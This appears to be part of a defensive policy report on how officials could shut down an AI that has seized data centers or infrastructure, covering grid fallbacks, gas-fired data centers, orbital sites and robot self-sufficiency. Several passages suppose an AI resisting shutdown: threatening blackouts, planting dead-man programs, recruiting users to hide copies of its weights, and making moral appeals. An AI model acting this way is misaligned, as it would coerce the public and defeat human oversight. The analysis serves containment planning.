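Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that power makes a side's threats more believable but its promises less so, because a strong side can easily make another demand later. They tested this on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to some disputed islands. The researchers varied which country was militarily stronger in the region and whether China had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam. When China was stronger, people found its threat more believable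 and its promise less believable. They found the promise more believable when China had kept the earlier deal. People were more willing to accept the demand when they believed both the threat and the promise.

The experiment asked ordinary citizens about a country, so it is only a rough guide to how officials would treat an AI. But an AI would find it especially hard to convince people that it wouldn't punish them if they complied. It has no record of keeping deals, people can't reliably inspect its plans, and another copy might not consider itself bound by the promise. Even strong states' threats succeed only about a third of the time, according to *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025), often because the target expects punishment even if it complies.

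Suppose an AI threatens a blackout that would do $10 billion of damage. Officials estimate a 30% chance that it will cause the blackout if they attack, and a 20% chance that it will eventually cause one if they leave it alone. Leaving it alone lowers the expected damage from $3 billion to $2 billion, so the benefit is $1 billion rather than the full $10 billion. Officials would have to weigh that benefit against whatever else the AI might do with the extra time.

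The AI could make its threat more believable by briefly cutting off one town. It could also plant a program that does the threatened damage unless the AI keeps sending it a signal. The program could still work after the AI was suddenly shut down, but a broken cable might also set it off. That risk would give people good reason to try to disable the program even if they had planned to leave the AI alone.

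### Threatening the AI in return

Countries discourage attacks on their power grids partly by threatening to retaliate. Carlsmith points out that an AI may lack the "return address" this requires. Nobody can strike back at an AI's copies without knowing where they are, and an AI with good backups might lose little from a strike even if some copies were found.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that human enemies often contain a war by observing limits that matter to both sides. An AI may have no cities or civilians, so an agreement to spare hospitals would protect only people. People would therefore have to rely more on reducing the damage an AI can do than on threatening it.

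An AI's position isn't always so secure, though. In the captured data center case, everyone knows where the data center is. If the AI's chips draw power from the regional grid, blacking out the region would also leave the AI running on backup fuel. And once it has caused the blackout, it can no longer deter people by threatening one, so they have less reason to hold back.

### Whether giving in buys safety

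Goldstein uses a standard model of war in which two sides either fight over resources or agree to split them. Fighting destroys some of the resources, so some split is better for both sides, provided they agree on their odds of winning and trust each other to keep the deal.

If p is the AI's chance of winning and d is the share of the contested resources that fighting destroys, the AI can expect p(1 − d) from a fight and people can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). With p at 50% and d at 20%, each side expects 40%, so both do better with an even split. If the AI then gains hardware and its chance of winning rises to 80%, it expects 64% from a fight and people expect 16%, so it has reason to demand a new deal. People who foresee this may prefer to fight early.

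Goldstein thinks this problem would be unusually severe with AI because its abilities can improve suddenly. The problem also makes it hard to bargain over an off switch, because an AI that accepted one would be weaker afterwards, and people could then demand more.

The model is about AI systems that can compete with human states. In a partial seizure the AI is usually much weaker than that, so people have less reason to offer it anything. But the model does suggest that people can wait without the AI's position improving if they can stop it from gaining chips, money and copies. Otherwise, concessions mostly give the AI time to grow stronger.

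### How often ransomware victims pay

Ransomware attacks are the best real-world evidence of how organizations respond to threats against their computers. Criminals encrypt an organization's files and demand money for the key, or steal data and threaten to publish it.

Among 1,214 organizations whose data criminals had encrypted, 48% paid a ransom, according to Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026). Coveware by Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) reports that 19% of clients of Coveware, a company that helps victims respond, paid in April to June 2026, the lowest share on record. Among clients who had only had data stolen, the share was 15%. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* estimates that 28.8% of victims paid in 2025, down from 78.9% in 2022. The estimates count different victims, but most organizations evidently can refuse to pay.

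State and local governments in the Sophos survey paid far more often (72%) than other sectors, such as retail (32%). Sophos suggests that public bodies are under pressure to restore services quickly. Energy companies and utilities (47%) and healthcare (45%) were close to the average, so danger to life alone doesn't seem to determine whether victims pay. These figures are rough because the sectors averaged fewer than 90 victims each.

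Paying a ransom can be cheaper in the short run than refusing. Coveware by Veeam describes two casino companies that criminals attacked within days of each other in 2023. One reportedly paid $15 million, while the other refused and lost an estimated $100 million over ten days of disruption.

But victims don't always get what they pay for. Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast, paid about $4.4 million in May 2021, but the criminals' decryption tool was so slow that the company relied on its own backups. The pipeline was still shut for five days. When police took over the LockBit gang's servers in 2024, they found data that victims had paid the gang to delete. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes a June 2026 attack on the software company Klue, after which somebody reportedly paid to have the stolen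 data deleted, but another criminal group had kept samples.

A ransomware victim can test a decryption key at once but can't check that the criminal has deleted every copy of a stolen file. Similarly, if an AI handed back the passwords to a power grid as part of a deal, engineers could confirm that they worked but would struggle to prove that the AI had left itself no other way in.

Giving in to an AI is probably more dangerous than paying a ransomware gang. Gangs mostly want money, and many leave once they have it. An AI that wants to keep its hardware is asking people to leave it running, so each week they comply gives it another week to prepare.

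### Dependence without a threat

An AI doesn't need to threaten anyone if many people will suffer when it stops. Accidental outages show what a shutdown might cost.

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and some emergency call centers had trouble taking calls. One estimate put the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies at $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines took about five days to recover. People restoring services after an AI shutdown could face similar delays.

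The cloud concentrates this risk in a few places. In October 2025, a fault in Amazon's northern Virginia cloud region disrupted banks, messaging apps and government websites for about 15 hours. A year later, a power failure at one Google data center in London affected services across Europe, according to Netzwoche's *Störung bei Google Cloud beeinträchtigt zahlreiche Dienste in der Schweiz und Europa* (2026). One of those services was the online bank Revolut, which has 1.3 million customers in Switzerland. Officials who order a data center shut down may not know who depends on it in other countries.

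Haranas (2026) reports in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* that a Microsoft outage in November 2026 hit police departments, schools and governments as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. AI companies and emergency services can depend on the same cloud, so a shutdown aimed at one could hit the other. Gioino (2026) reports in *The whole internet screams at once* that Americans filed 6.4 million complaints on the outage-tracking site Downdetector in one week that month, as Microsoft, Apple, the bank Chase and the US aviation regulator all had failures. Downdetector's head of research considered the timing partly a coincidence and saw a falling trend, so the cluster doesn't prove that computer systems are becoming more fragile.

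Haranas cites a figure from New Relic that puts the average cost of a serious business outage at $1.85 million an hour. Millward (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)*, cites about $900,000 an hour from Splunk. New Relic and Splunk both sell monitoring software, so they have a reason to stress the cost. At those rates, closing a data center that 100 such businesses rely on would cost between $2.2 billion and $4.4 billion a day. That is less than half a percent of the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise, but about 40 to 90 times the $50 million stolen in the rented compute case. Officials would therefore need a rough idea of how dangerous the AI was to judge whether the shutdown was worth the cost.

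Those figures cover computing in general, and there is less data on how much critical services depend on AI itself. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which almost a quarter used AI agents at least moderately. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used AI predictions built into their patient records.

Organizations can use AI without depending on it. A hospital that loses a program for predicting which patients will get worse can still treat them, and a company may be able to switch to another developer's model. Dependence becomes harder to undo as people lose practice working without AI. In 2025, researchers at four Polish clinics reported that doctors who were used to working with AI found precancerous growths in 22% of the colonoscopies they did without it, compared with 28% before the clinics introduced it. The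 comparison wasn't a randomized trial, so other changes may explain some of the drop.

Jackson suggests that data centers prepare to stop one customer's AI without turning off everything else. At present, one misbehaving system is hard to pick out from the others in the building. An operator who could identify it could stop it with much less disruption, at least while the AI didn't control the building's own software.

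### Running services by hand

A manual fallback is a way to provide a service without the computers that normally control it. It requires equipment that people can operate directly and enough staff who know how to do it.

On December 23, 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian power companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. The hackers had also damaged control equipment, so the companies had to run parts of the grid by hand for months.

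In May 2021, ransomware forced Ireland's national health service to turn off its computers. Hospital staff went back to paper and canceled many appointments. The government refused to pay. The criminals handed over a working key for free within a week, but full recovery still took about four months.

The table gives a rough picture of what different sectors have kept. Individual countries and companies vary widely.

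| Sector | What people can do by hand | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Open and close breakers at substations, and direct power stations by phone | Too few trained crews for every site |
| Water | Work many pumps and valves on site | Most pumps still need electricity |
| Hospitals | Treat patients using paper records | Slower care, with scans and test results hard to share |
| Aviation | Fly the aircraft and direct traffic by radio | Far fewer flights |
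| Card payments | Accept cash | Many people carry little of it |
| Cloud software | Very little | Customers need another provider and a recent backup |

Jackson recommends keeping manual or older systems for infrastructure even though they are less efficient. Companies have a reason not to, since they would pay to maintain these systems every year and may never use them. Governments could require regular drills, which would also show whether staff still know how to run the fallback systems. An AI's threats are less useful if it knows a fallback exists. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes resilience as a way to deter AI-driven conflict between countries.

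### People who defend the AI

Carlsmith expects that an AI might win human help through payment, promises, persuasion or blackmail. Some people would help it without any encouragement. A cloud company may not want to lose a customer who pays on time, and a business built around a model may sue to keep it running. Government compensation could weaken those objections.

Users can also become strongly attached to an AI. In August 2025, OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they missed the old model's personality, and OpenAI brought it back for paying customers within days. GPT-4o had done nothing to organize the protests. An AI that wanted to survive could ask for support, and even a tiny share of its users might be enough. If it had ten million users and one in 100,000 agreed to hide a copy, it would have 100 hiding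 places, provided those users could obtain the weights.

Other people might object to a shutdown on principle. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that giving AI systems some legal rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts, could reduce the risk of violent conflict. They propose this as a safety measure, but supporters of an AI that had seized a data center could use the same argument to defend it. Carlsmith warns that AI systems would have a reason to make moral appeals whether or not the appeals were justified, though he expects that some would be justified.

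Officials could partly answer this objection by switching the AI off without deleting it. If they kept a copy of its weights on a locked-up drive, a court could decide later what to do with the AI. Keeping that copy is compatible with eradication, which concerns copies outside human control, but somebody would have to guard the drive from the AI's supporters.

### When to act

Preparation reduces the losses from a shutdown but gives the AI more time. In an illustrative example, a shutdown causes a loss of 100 units today, or 40 after two weeks of training crews and moving essential services elsewhere. Each week of waiting adds three percentage points to the risk of losing another 1,000 units. The expected loss from waiting two weeks is therefore 40 + 0.06 × 1,000 = 100 units, the same as from acting now.

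Small changes reverse the decision.

| Change | Cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting two weeks | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | Either |
| Risk grows by two points a week | 100 | 80 | Wait |
| Risk grows by four points a week | 100 | 120 | Act now |
| Preparation lowers the cost only to 50 | 100 | 110 | Act now |
| The possible loss is 800 | 100 | 88 | Wait |

Nobody could estimate the weekly risk to within one percentage point, so officials shouldn't base the decision on a calculation like this alone, but it can help them choose what to do first. Each week of waiting adds 30 to the expected cost because of the added risk, so they should keep preparing only while another week would lower the cost of a shutdown by more than that. If the first week alone lowered the cost of a shutdown to 55, the best plan would be to wait one week, for an expected total of 85.

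They could also make waiting safer. If cutting some of the AI's network links reduced the added risk to one point a week, waiting two weeks would cost 60. But the AI might notice the links going down or the crews training and carry out its threat early. People who prepare before any crisis avoid this problem because they can shut the AI down on the first day, at a cost of 40.

### The power grid case, worked through

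Suppose the regional grid serves five million people through 400 substations, and the AI threatens to black out the region if anyone disconnects it. The power company has 600 people who can run a substation by hand. Two-person crews working three shifts need six people per site, so the company can staff 100 of the 400 substations.

Disconnecting the control software wouldn't cause a blackout by itself. Breakers normally stay as they are, and protective devices at each substation open them if there is a fault. Power stations adjust their output automatically when the grid's frequency changes, and operators can manage the rest by phone for a while. The danger is that the AI might open breakers before people cut it off, or leave instructions in the equipment that take effect later.

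Many substations have a switch that turns off remote control so that crews can work safely. If the switch physically breaks the control circuit, the AI can't operate the breakers over the network. The company picks the 100 substations that matter most to hospitals, water pumps and power stations. It briefs crews in person, since the AI may be reading its email. At 5:00 a.m. on a Sunday, when people use little electricity, the crews turn off remote control at all 100 substations while technicians cut the control center's links to the other 300.

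Suppose the AI still opens the breakers at 60 of the unstaffed substations. Each serves 12,500 people, so 750,000 lose power. Thirty of the off-duty crews drive out to close the breakers. Each crew restores two substations, taking three hours per site including the journey, so everyone has power again by about 11:00.

If nobody could run the equipment by hand, the AI might cut power to all five million people. Restarting a dead grid is slow because many power stations need outside electricity to start. Spain and Portugal took most of a day to restore power in 2025 with control systems they could trust, so three days without trustworthy systems seems plausible. If each person normally uses 1.4 kilowatts and every missing kilowatt-hour costs society $10, the three-day blackout would cost about $5 billion and the six-hour one about $63 million. Neither figure includes deaths, which would be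 much more likely in the longer blackout as hospitals ran out of generator fuel and towns ran out of water.

The AI could cause more damage by disabling the protective devices and overloading large transformers, which are slow to replace. Spending a few days discreetly checking those devices would probably be worth the risk, but spending two weeks training extra crews might not be, because the AI would be more likely to notice and could use the time to plant more delayed instructions.

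After that Sunday, engineers would have to rebuild the control center's software from clean copies while crews kept running substations by hand, probably for weeks. Neighboring power companies could lend staff. The AI may be unharmed, since a grid control room rarely contains AI chips and the commands were probably coming from a data center elsewhere. After recapturing the grid, people would still have to find the AI and keep it from getting back in.

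## On-site power and hard-to-reach data centers

A growing number of data centers generate their own electricity, so an AI in one could keep running even if people shut down the regional grid. Companies also want to put data centers in orbit, and a few already operate under the sea or inside mountains. All of this could make it harder to meet the third condition for a reversal, that people can find and reach the hardware.

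### Why developers build their own power plants

Data centers use on-site power mainly because it is faster. A grid connection in the United States takes 36 to 84 months, according to Rabobank, a Dutch bank, while a data center takes 12 to 24 months to build. The queue is also growing. Thomas, who runs Cleanview, a firm that tracks data centers and power plants, reports in *Bypassing the Grid* that large new customers had asked the Texas grid operator for about 226 gigawatts by November 2025, up from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024.

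Building a power plant costs more than connecting to the grid, but developers accept the extra cost because AI computing earns so much. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that a plant for a one-gigawatt data center costs about $5 billion, which an AI company could earn back in 20 days. Even at Thomas's much lower revenue figure of $10–12 billion per gigawatt a year, the plant would cost only about five months of revenue.

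The 2025 Texas law makes it easier to disconnect large customers, such as data centers, from the grid. Thomas suggests that it may also have pushed some developers towards making their own power instead of relying on the grid.

Most on-site plants burn natural gas. Some use turbines adapted from aircraft engines, which produce 30 to 115 megawatts each. Others use piston engines of 0.5 to 20 megawatts, so a large site may need hundreds. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Many sites add batteries because AI training makes demand jump faster than a turbine can follow. At Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older Memphis site, demand jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second.

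Nuclear plants are much further off. Fermi America plans four reactors totaling 4.5 gigawatts for its Texas campus, but the campus's first two gigawatts will come entirely from gas.

### How much computing has its own power

Cleanview counts 4.9 gigawatts of on-site gas plants operating at US data centers and 15.8 gigawatts under construction, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). In June, Cleanview counted about two gigawatts and expected roughly three by the end of the year. It has since widened its tracking, which may explain part of the increase.

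Plants need spare capacity and must also power cooling, so they support less computing than these totals suggest. Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site plants to power about three gigawatts of US computing hardware by the end of 2026. If all US data center hardware draws 30 to 50 gigawatts, which is a rough assumption, that is 6–10% of existing capacity.

The planned share is larger. In mid-2026, Thomas found that more than a quarter of proposed US data center capacity was planned with on-site power. Estimates of the total range from Cleanview's 115 gigawatts to the nonprofit Global Energy Monitor's 189 gigawatts, reported in Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026).

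Developers won't build all of it. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that operators will use about 25% of the power planned for sites above 100 megawatts. A quarter of Cleanview's total would be about 29 gigawatts, which is within the range of a separate S&P Global forecast that on-site plants will serve 22 to 32 gigawatts of data center demand by 2030.

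### Which sites can run without the grid

Backup diesel lasts only about two days. To run longer without the grid, a site needs a continuous fuel supply and a plant that can carry its full load. Holbrook and colleagues compare versions of a 1,000-megawatt data center. A version with a 250-megawatt plant has to import the other 750 megawatts, so cutting the grid connection would stop most of it, while a version with a 1,200-megawatt plant could keep running.

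| Site | On-site power | Grid connection |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 and 2, Memphis area | 1,498 MW of gas turbines operating in mid-2026 | Colossus 1 has one, and Colossus 2 is getting a larger one |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (OpenAI) | 360 MW of gas turbines, complete | Yes, and the turbines will become backup |
| Vantage, Sterling, Virginia | 132 MW, operating | Planned |
| Socrates, Ohio (Meta) | 400 MW of gas plants, due in 2026 | None |
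| Stargate Frontier, Texas (OpenAI) | 2,582 MW of gas engines, with a permit | None |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico (OpenAI) | 2,450 MW of fuel cells, delayed | None at first |

Many of these sites will join the grid later. Elon Musk said on November 29 that Colossus 2 was getting a grid connection for almost one more gigawatt, but the power company has not confirmed the size or date (Voltgrid News, *SpaceX Colossus 2*, 2026). A venture near Midland, Texas, plans to supply an unnamed AI lab with 486 megawatts of on-site power by late 2027 and might add a grid connection in 2029 (EconoTimes, *Vistra, Diamondback and Helix Target 486 MW for West Texas AI Campus*, 2026).

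Connecting these sites to the grid later won't make them easier to shut down if the owner keeps the gas plant as backup. People would have to cut off both power supplies, and the gas plant could run as long as gas came through the pipeline.

### What an on-site plant depends on

A site with its own power plant still depends on outside people and companies. The times below are rough estimates for a gas-fired site of about one gigawatt.

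| Supply | Who can cut it off | How long the site keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline gas | Pipeline company | Under an hour on gas left in the pipe, then a few hours on batteries or about two days on diesel, if it has them |
| Stored liquefied gas | Site staff, or delivery companies once the tanks run low | Hours to days |
| Cooling water | Water company or site staff | Hours if cooling relies on evaporation, much longer if it uses sealed loops |
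| Operators | Their employer | Days to weeks, with more and more faults |
| Spare parts | Manufacturers | Months to years, with falling output |

The gas pipeline is the best place to stop such a site. Holbrook and colleagues describe a contract for 150 million cubic feet of gas a day, enough for about 750 megawatts of engines. At that rate, a one-gigawatt plant burns about 236,000 cubic meters an hour. A 16-inch pipeline, the size that serves the Abilene plant, holds roughly 320,000 cubic meters along 50 kilometers at 50 times atmospheric pressure. If the plant can use half of that before the pressure gets too low, closing a valve 50 kilometers away would shut it down in about 40 minutes.

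Batteries would not help for long. At one of Meta's planned Ohio sites, they could supply the full 350 megawatts for about two hours. Generating one gigawatt for two days would take about 19,000 cubic meters of stored liquefied gas, or seven to eight Olympic swimming pools. Delivering it by road would take around nine tankers an hour. An AI could hardly build up a reserve that large in secret.

Outsiders have already held up some of these projects. The pipeline for Project Jupiter was due to enter service on August 15, 2026, but it had no approved route on that date. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027. Marcellus Drilling News' *AI Giant Anthropic Tells Wall Street It Needs Gas—and Pipelines* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which plans to run some data centers on their own gas plants, is also worried about pipeline capacity.

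Cutting off cooling water is a less reliable way to stop a site. A 100-megawatt site that sheds all its heat by evaporation needs about 150 tonnes of water an hour, so a 1,000-tonne tank would last less than seven hours. But many sites use sealed loops, and piston engines can shed their heat through radiators. Some turbines inject water to reduce pollution, but an AI that ignored the air permit might be able to run them without the water.

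On-site power plants depend more on mechanics as their equipment ages. The engines planned for Stargate Frontier need major work after 60,000 to 80,000 hours, or 7.5 to 10 years of normal use. With 620 engines on staggered schedules, mechanics would overhaul one every four to six days. Equipment can also break down long before it is due for an overhaul. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* reports cracked turbines at Colossus and a failure at Vantage's Virginia plant that left the site on diesel for nearly 24 hours. Developers without their own maintenance experts have been calling power companies for help.

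A solar site would have no fuel line to close. But supplying 100 megawatts around the clock would take roughly ten square kilometers of panels and a very large battery, so the site would be easy to find. Holbrook and colleagues add that a site running only on solar panels and batteries may have trouble clearing its own short circuits, because these sources deliver much less current into a fault than an engine does. Google is building large solar and battery projects for its data centers but keeps those sites on the grid.

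### Shutting down a site that makes its own power

If the captured data center had its own gas plant, the power company couldn't cut off its electricity, and people couldn't use the power company's meter to check whether the monitoring screens were accurate. They could use the pipeline company's flow meter instead, since fuel use closely follows electricity output.

Stopping the generators one at a time would also take much longer. Four crews could stop 40 diesel generators in half an hour, but at the same pace they would need almost eight hours for 620 gas engines. Closing the main gas valve would stop all the engines at once, but the crews would still have to disconnect the batteries or wait for them to run down.

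The job would be easier in one respect, because shutting down an off-grid site doesn't black out the neighbors, and closing a pipeline that serves only the data center doesn't cut off anyone else's gas. At some sites, a separate company runs the power plant, so officials would have a second company to call if they couldn't trust the data center's owner. For example, VoltaGrid received the permit for Stargate Frontier's engines (Thomas 2026, *Texas Clears the Way*).

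These plants are also hard to hide. Cleanview finds them through permits and satellite images, and *This permit, common for dry cleaners* (Simon, 2026) includes a thermal image of a turbine running at Abilene. On-site power makes a shutdown slower and less familiar, but it gives an AI little protection from people who can reach the gas valve.

### Data centers in orbit

On November 25, 2026, the US government authorized SpaceX to launch up to a million data center satellites, according to AFP's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites* (2026). *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) reports that the project, called Starmind, would use satellites 70 to 75 meters across at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometers. Nvidia has redesigned one of its AI computing platforms for space, and Google has ordered a rocket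 launch for its own project, Suncatcher.

The hardware companies have put in orbit is far smaller. In November 2025, the startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 chip. China had launched 12 satellites for a computing network six months earlier.

In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) expects SpaceX to build a pilot fleet at most. SpaceX says its goal would take thousands of launches a year, but its Starship rocket has approval or clearance for only about 145 a year and has reached orbit just twice. Canales used to work for Viasat, which petitioned the regulator over the plan, but the launch figures strongly support the forecast on their own.

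Heat is another obstacle, because a satellite can get rid of it only by radiating it. At 60°C, a flat panel radiating from both sides sheds about 1.25 kilowatts per square meter at best. A 100-kilowatt satellite would need about 80 square meters of panel, which is manageable, but matching a 100-megawatt data center would take 1,000 such satellites.

A single satellite of that size could still run one copy of a model with five trillion weights, because 100 kilowatts would support about 116 H100 chips at Colossus 2's ratio of chips to power.

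People could disable such satellites without going near them. The operator could order them to shut down or burn up in the atmosphere. If the AI had taken over the command system, people could close the ground stations that connect the satellites to the internet. That would work less well if the satellites passed data to one another by laser and could reach customers' small dishes, as SpaceX's Starlink satellites do. Officials might then have to jam the signals or find the dishes.

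Shooting satellites down would be a poor option. When Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in 2021, it created more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. Debris at an altitude of 1,000 kilometers can stay in orbit for centuries.

An AI in orbit would also slowly lose its hardware. Nobody can replace a failed chip there, and SpaceX designs its Starlink satellites to last about five years. People who controlled the rocket launch sites could block replacements. That would probably contain the AI, but they would be unlikely to get the chips back.

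### Data centers under the sea and underground

Microsoft ran 864 servers in a sealed steel cylinder off Scotland's Orkney Islands from 2018 to 2020. The servers failed at one-eighth the rate of similar ones on land, but Microsoft later dropped the idea. Chinese companies have gone further, with commercial modules off Hainan and a project near Shanghai that is planned to reach 24 megawatts. The sea cools these sites, and a cable carries their data. Anyone who can reach the cable's landing point can isolate them, but retrieving the drives takes a ship and a crane.

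Bunkers protect servers better from bombs than from police raids. In 2019, more than 600 German officers seized equipment in a raid on the "CyberBunker", a former military bunker whose owners rented servers to criminals. An AI's human helpers could make such a raid harder, but they would need food and fuel.

Underground sites also need electricity, fresh air and a way to get rid of heat, and some of the equipment that provides these is usually on the surface. In June 2025, Israel bombed Iran's nuclear site at Natanz, destroying its substation and backup generators. At first, the International Atomic Energy Agency found no sign of a direct hit on the underground hall, but it warned that the loss of power might have damaged the centrifuges inside. Computers survive power cuts much better than centrifuges, so a similar attack would stop an AI without destroying its weights.

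### Governments that refuse to help

A hostile government can be a bigger obstacle than any depth of rock, because it can guard the site, repair the power supply and keep gas flowing.

Other countries could try to cut the site's international network links, which might contain the AI but would leave it running. They could also withhold new chips and spare parts, but the site might run for years before that had much effect. Sabotage is possible even when a site has no internet connection. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, wrecked roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz. But its creators needed a long time to prepare it, and an AI could make many copies of itself in a few hours.

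Most of the largest AI sites are in the United States, so this problem is smaller today than it could become. North America's share of the power in new proposals for giant data centers fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026). The share for Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14% to 21%. Many of the new host countries would presumably cooperate, but officials would have to persuade each government, perhaps at short notice.

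The best hope is that a government would see an AI outside its control as a threat to itself. If it believed the evidence, it might then shut down the site without outside pressure.

### Bigger sites and scattered computing

Developers are concentrating more computing power at single sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that Project Jupiter will hold the equivalent of 5.1 million H100 chips by late 2028, over four times as many as Colossus 2 had in August 2026. SpaceX wants up to six gigawatts for one Arizona campus, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft are backing gas plants about 30 miles apart in West Texas that could together produce more than ten gigawatts.

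Training has favored large sites because the chips must keep exchanging results. Thomas's claim that training requires all the computing to be in one place is becoming less true. In late 2025, Microsoft said it had linked AI sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta so they could train models together.

Google DeepMind researchers showed in 2023 that groups of chips could train a small model while exchanging results only once every 500 steps. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each step takes ten seconds, and each exchange sends one terabyte over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. Each transfer would take 13 minutes, which is far too slow to do after every ten-second step. With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites would have 83 minutes to complete each transfer.

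In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a similar method to train a model with ten billion weights on machines in several countries. Some frontier models may be 500 times larger. Training them across a few huge sites now looks practical, but using thousands of small sites would be far harder.

Running a finished model takes much less power. One copy of a five-trillion-weight model needs 63 chips, which would draw about 54 kilowatts at Colossus 2's power per chip. They would fit in a few racks in an ordinary office building, where a diesel generator could run them on about 15 liters of fuel an hour. On-site power and remote locations would make little difference to a copy that small, because it could already hide among thousands of ordinary server rooms.

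Concentration is the stronger trend when a frontier model needs a great deal of computing, such as to train a successor or run hundreds of thousands of copies. People can find the sites that do this and cut off their gas. Small models are clearly more prone to dispersal because they can run on a single chip or a group of cheap household devices. A single copy of a frontier model falls in between. It needs expensive, closely linked chips, but too few to detect from satellite images or gas use.

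## Automated factories and robots in place of human workers

An AI in a guarded building with its own power plant would still lose hardware over time, because chips fail and pumps wear out. If people refused to do the repairs, the AI could keep only what its own robots could maintain. How long it lasted would depend on how much of the repair work the robots could do and whether it could find other people to do the rest.

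### When AI could do without people

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed a test for when AI no longer depends on humans. AI is self-sufficient if, after every person suddenly died, the remaining systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely, starting with the chips, factories, power plants and robots they already had. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might be possible within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

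Cotra's test depends on which machines are in place as well as on what AI can do. An AI that knows how to run a power station could still fail the test because nobody had installed the robots. But once AI can do the work, Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay its use in the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

Cotra debated these dates with Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026). Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

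Cotra and Lee agree more about the present. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee doesn't dispute this. Nobody has properly worked out the number, which would require listing every job involved, from mining raw materials to running the servers. Cotra would like someone to do this and track how the total changes.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how quickly that number will fall. Lee thinks robots' bodies are far from good enough, while Cotra thinks their main weakness is their software. Lee also expects AI to lack practical knowledge that workers have never written down, and he thinks people underestimate how long it takes to deploy machines in the physical world.

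Cotra also considers whether a superintelligent AI might bypass today's factories by directing laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. No such machines exist yet, so the available evidence is mostly about robots.

### What robots do reliably

The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, including more than 600,000 installed that year. The world average is 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one for every 66. South Korea has the highest ratio, with roughly one for every nine.

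Most factory robots are mechanical arms that repeat a few movements in a fixed place. They are fast and dependable, but people bring them parts and fix them when they break. Lee expects companies to keep automating this way, with machines doing 95–99% of a job and a person doing the rest. Output could then grow enormously even if factories never become able to run without people.

Humanoid robots, which have arms and usually legs, are supposed to do that remaining work. They can perform some narrow tasks well. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that robots from the sewing company Aitu separate pieces of fabric correctly 97% of the time when working with one type of fabric for one product. In a trial at an electronics manufacturer, another company's robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. Both figures come from the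 companies. Aitu's general manager said its robots still couldn't run a whole production process without people.

Humanoid robots are also slow. Tide News' *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026) describes an Aitu prototype taking ten seconds to move a piece of cloth onto a table. The company's chief executive put its efficiency at 20–30% of a person's. UBTech, one of the largest makers of humanoids, says its robots are about half as efficient as people and aims for 80% by 2027, according to VnExpress' *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans*.

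Both companies' robots need different hands for different tasks, and at UBTech a person has to swap them. This supports Lee's argument that human hands have far better touch and control than anything robot makers sell. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is more pessimistic. He wrote that today's humanoids "will not learn how to be dexterous" despite the money going into training them (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

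Remote control provides some evidence for Cotra's view. In 2024, researchers at Stanford University showed a two-armed robot cooking and doing laundry while a person guided its arms. The same hardware could do far fewer things when running on its own software, so the software must have been the main limit on those tasks. But a person was there to choose suitable tasks and repair the robot, and Lee thinks repair may be the harder problem. A business would have little use for a robot that needed a new elbow motor every week, however good its software.

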